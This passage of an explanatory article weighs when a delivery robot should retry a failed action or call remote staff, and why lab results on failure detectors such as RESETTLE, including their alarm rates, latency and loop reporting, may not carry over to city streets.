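After three failures, a fourth attempt has a one in six chance of working. If the penalty for calling remote staff is six times the penalty for an attempt, the fourth attempt just breaks even and a fifth is not worth making. When remote staff have a long queue, the penalty for calling is higher and the limit on attempts should rise, provided the robot is waiting somewhere harmless. On a tram track, the penalty for each attempt is so much higher that the robot should clear the track before doing anything else.

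### From the laboratory to the street

The lesson that a robot should change something relevant before it tries again probably applies to robots on the street too, but the success rates do not. Chen and colleagues' real arm was fixed to a table and did each task 20 times per version. Wang and colleagues also tested their system on a real mobile robot with two arms, which completed 13 of 20 trials with the added components and 5 of 20 without them. The improvement agrees with the simulations, but seven failures in 20 would be far too many for a delivery service.

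When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system detects most failures. In simulated scenes with a changed layout, RESETTLE's alarm went off in 92 per cent of failed runs and 13 per cent of successful ones. Suppose a pavement robot had an alarm with the same rates and failed in 20 of 1,000 deliveries. The alarm would go off in about 18 of the failed deliveries and 127 of the successful ones, so only about one in eight alarms would come from a failed delivery. That is acceptable if an alarm triggers a small correction, but if it triggered a call to remote assistance, most calls would waste the helper's time.

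Speed also matters more on a street. RESETTLE takes about 84 milliseconds to compute a correction, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 17 cm in that time. Chen and colleagues also measured a slower system that uses a vision-language model as a monitor. It took up to 1.3 seconds, or 2.6 m of travel. Neither figure includes the time the alarm signal takes to build up. RESETTLE also needs recordings of successful runs of the same task, which are easy to collect for stacking cubes but much harder to collect for every kerb and crossing in a city.

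Simulator tests also don't show how long a loop would last. In one set of Chen and colleagues' tests, a run ended after at most 400 steps, and the benchmark recorded a failed run the same way whether the arm had missed once or repeated the same movement until the end. Success rates alone therefore can't show whether a remedy stops loops. Researchers could also report how many near-identical attempts the robot made before it succeeded, changed its approach or ran out of steps.
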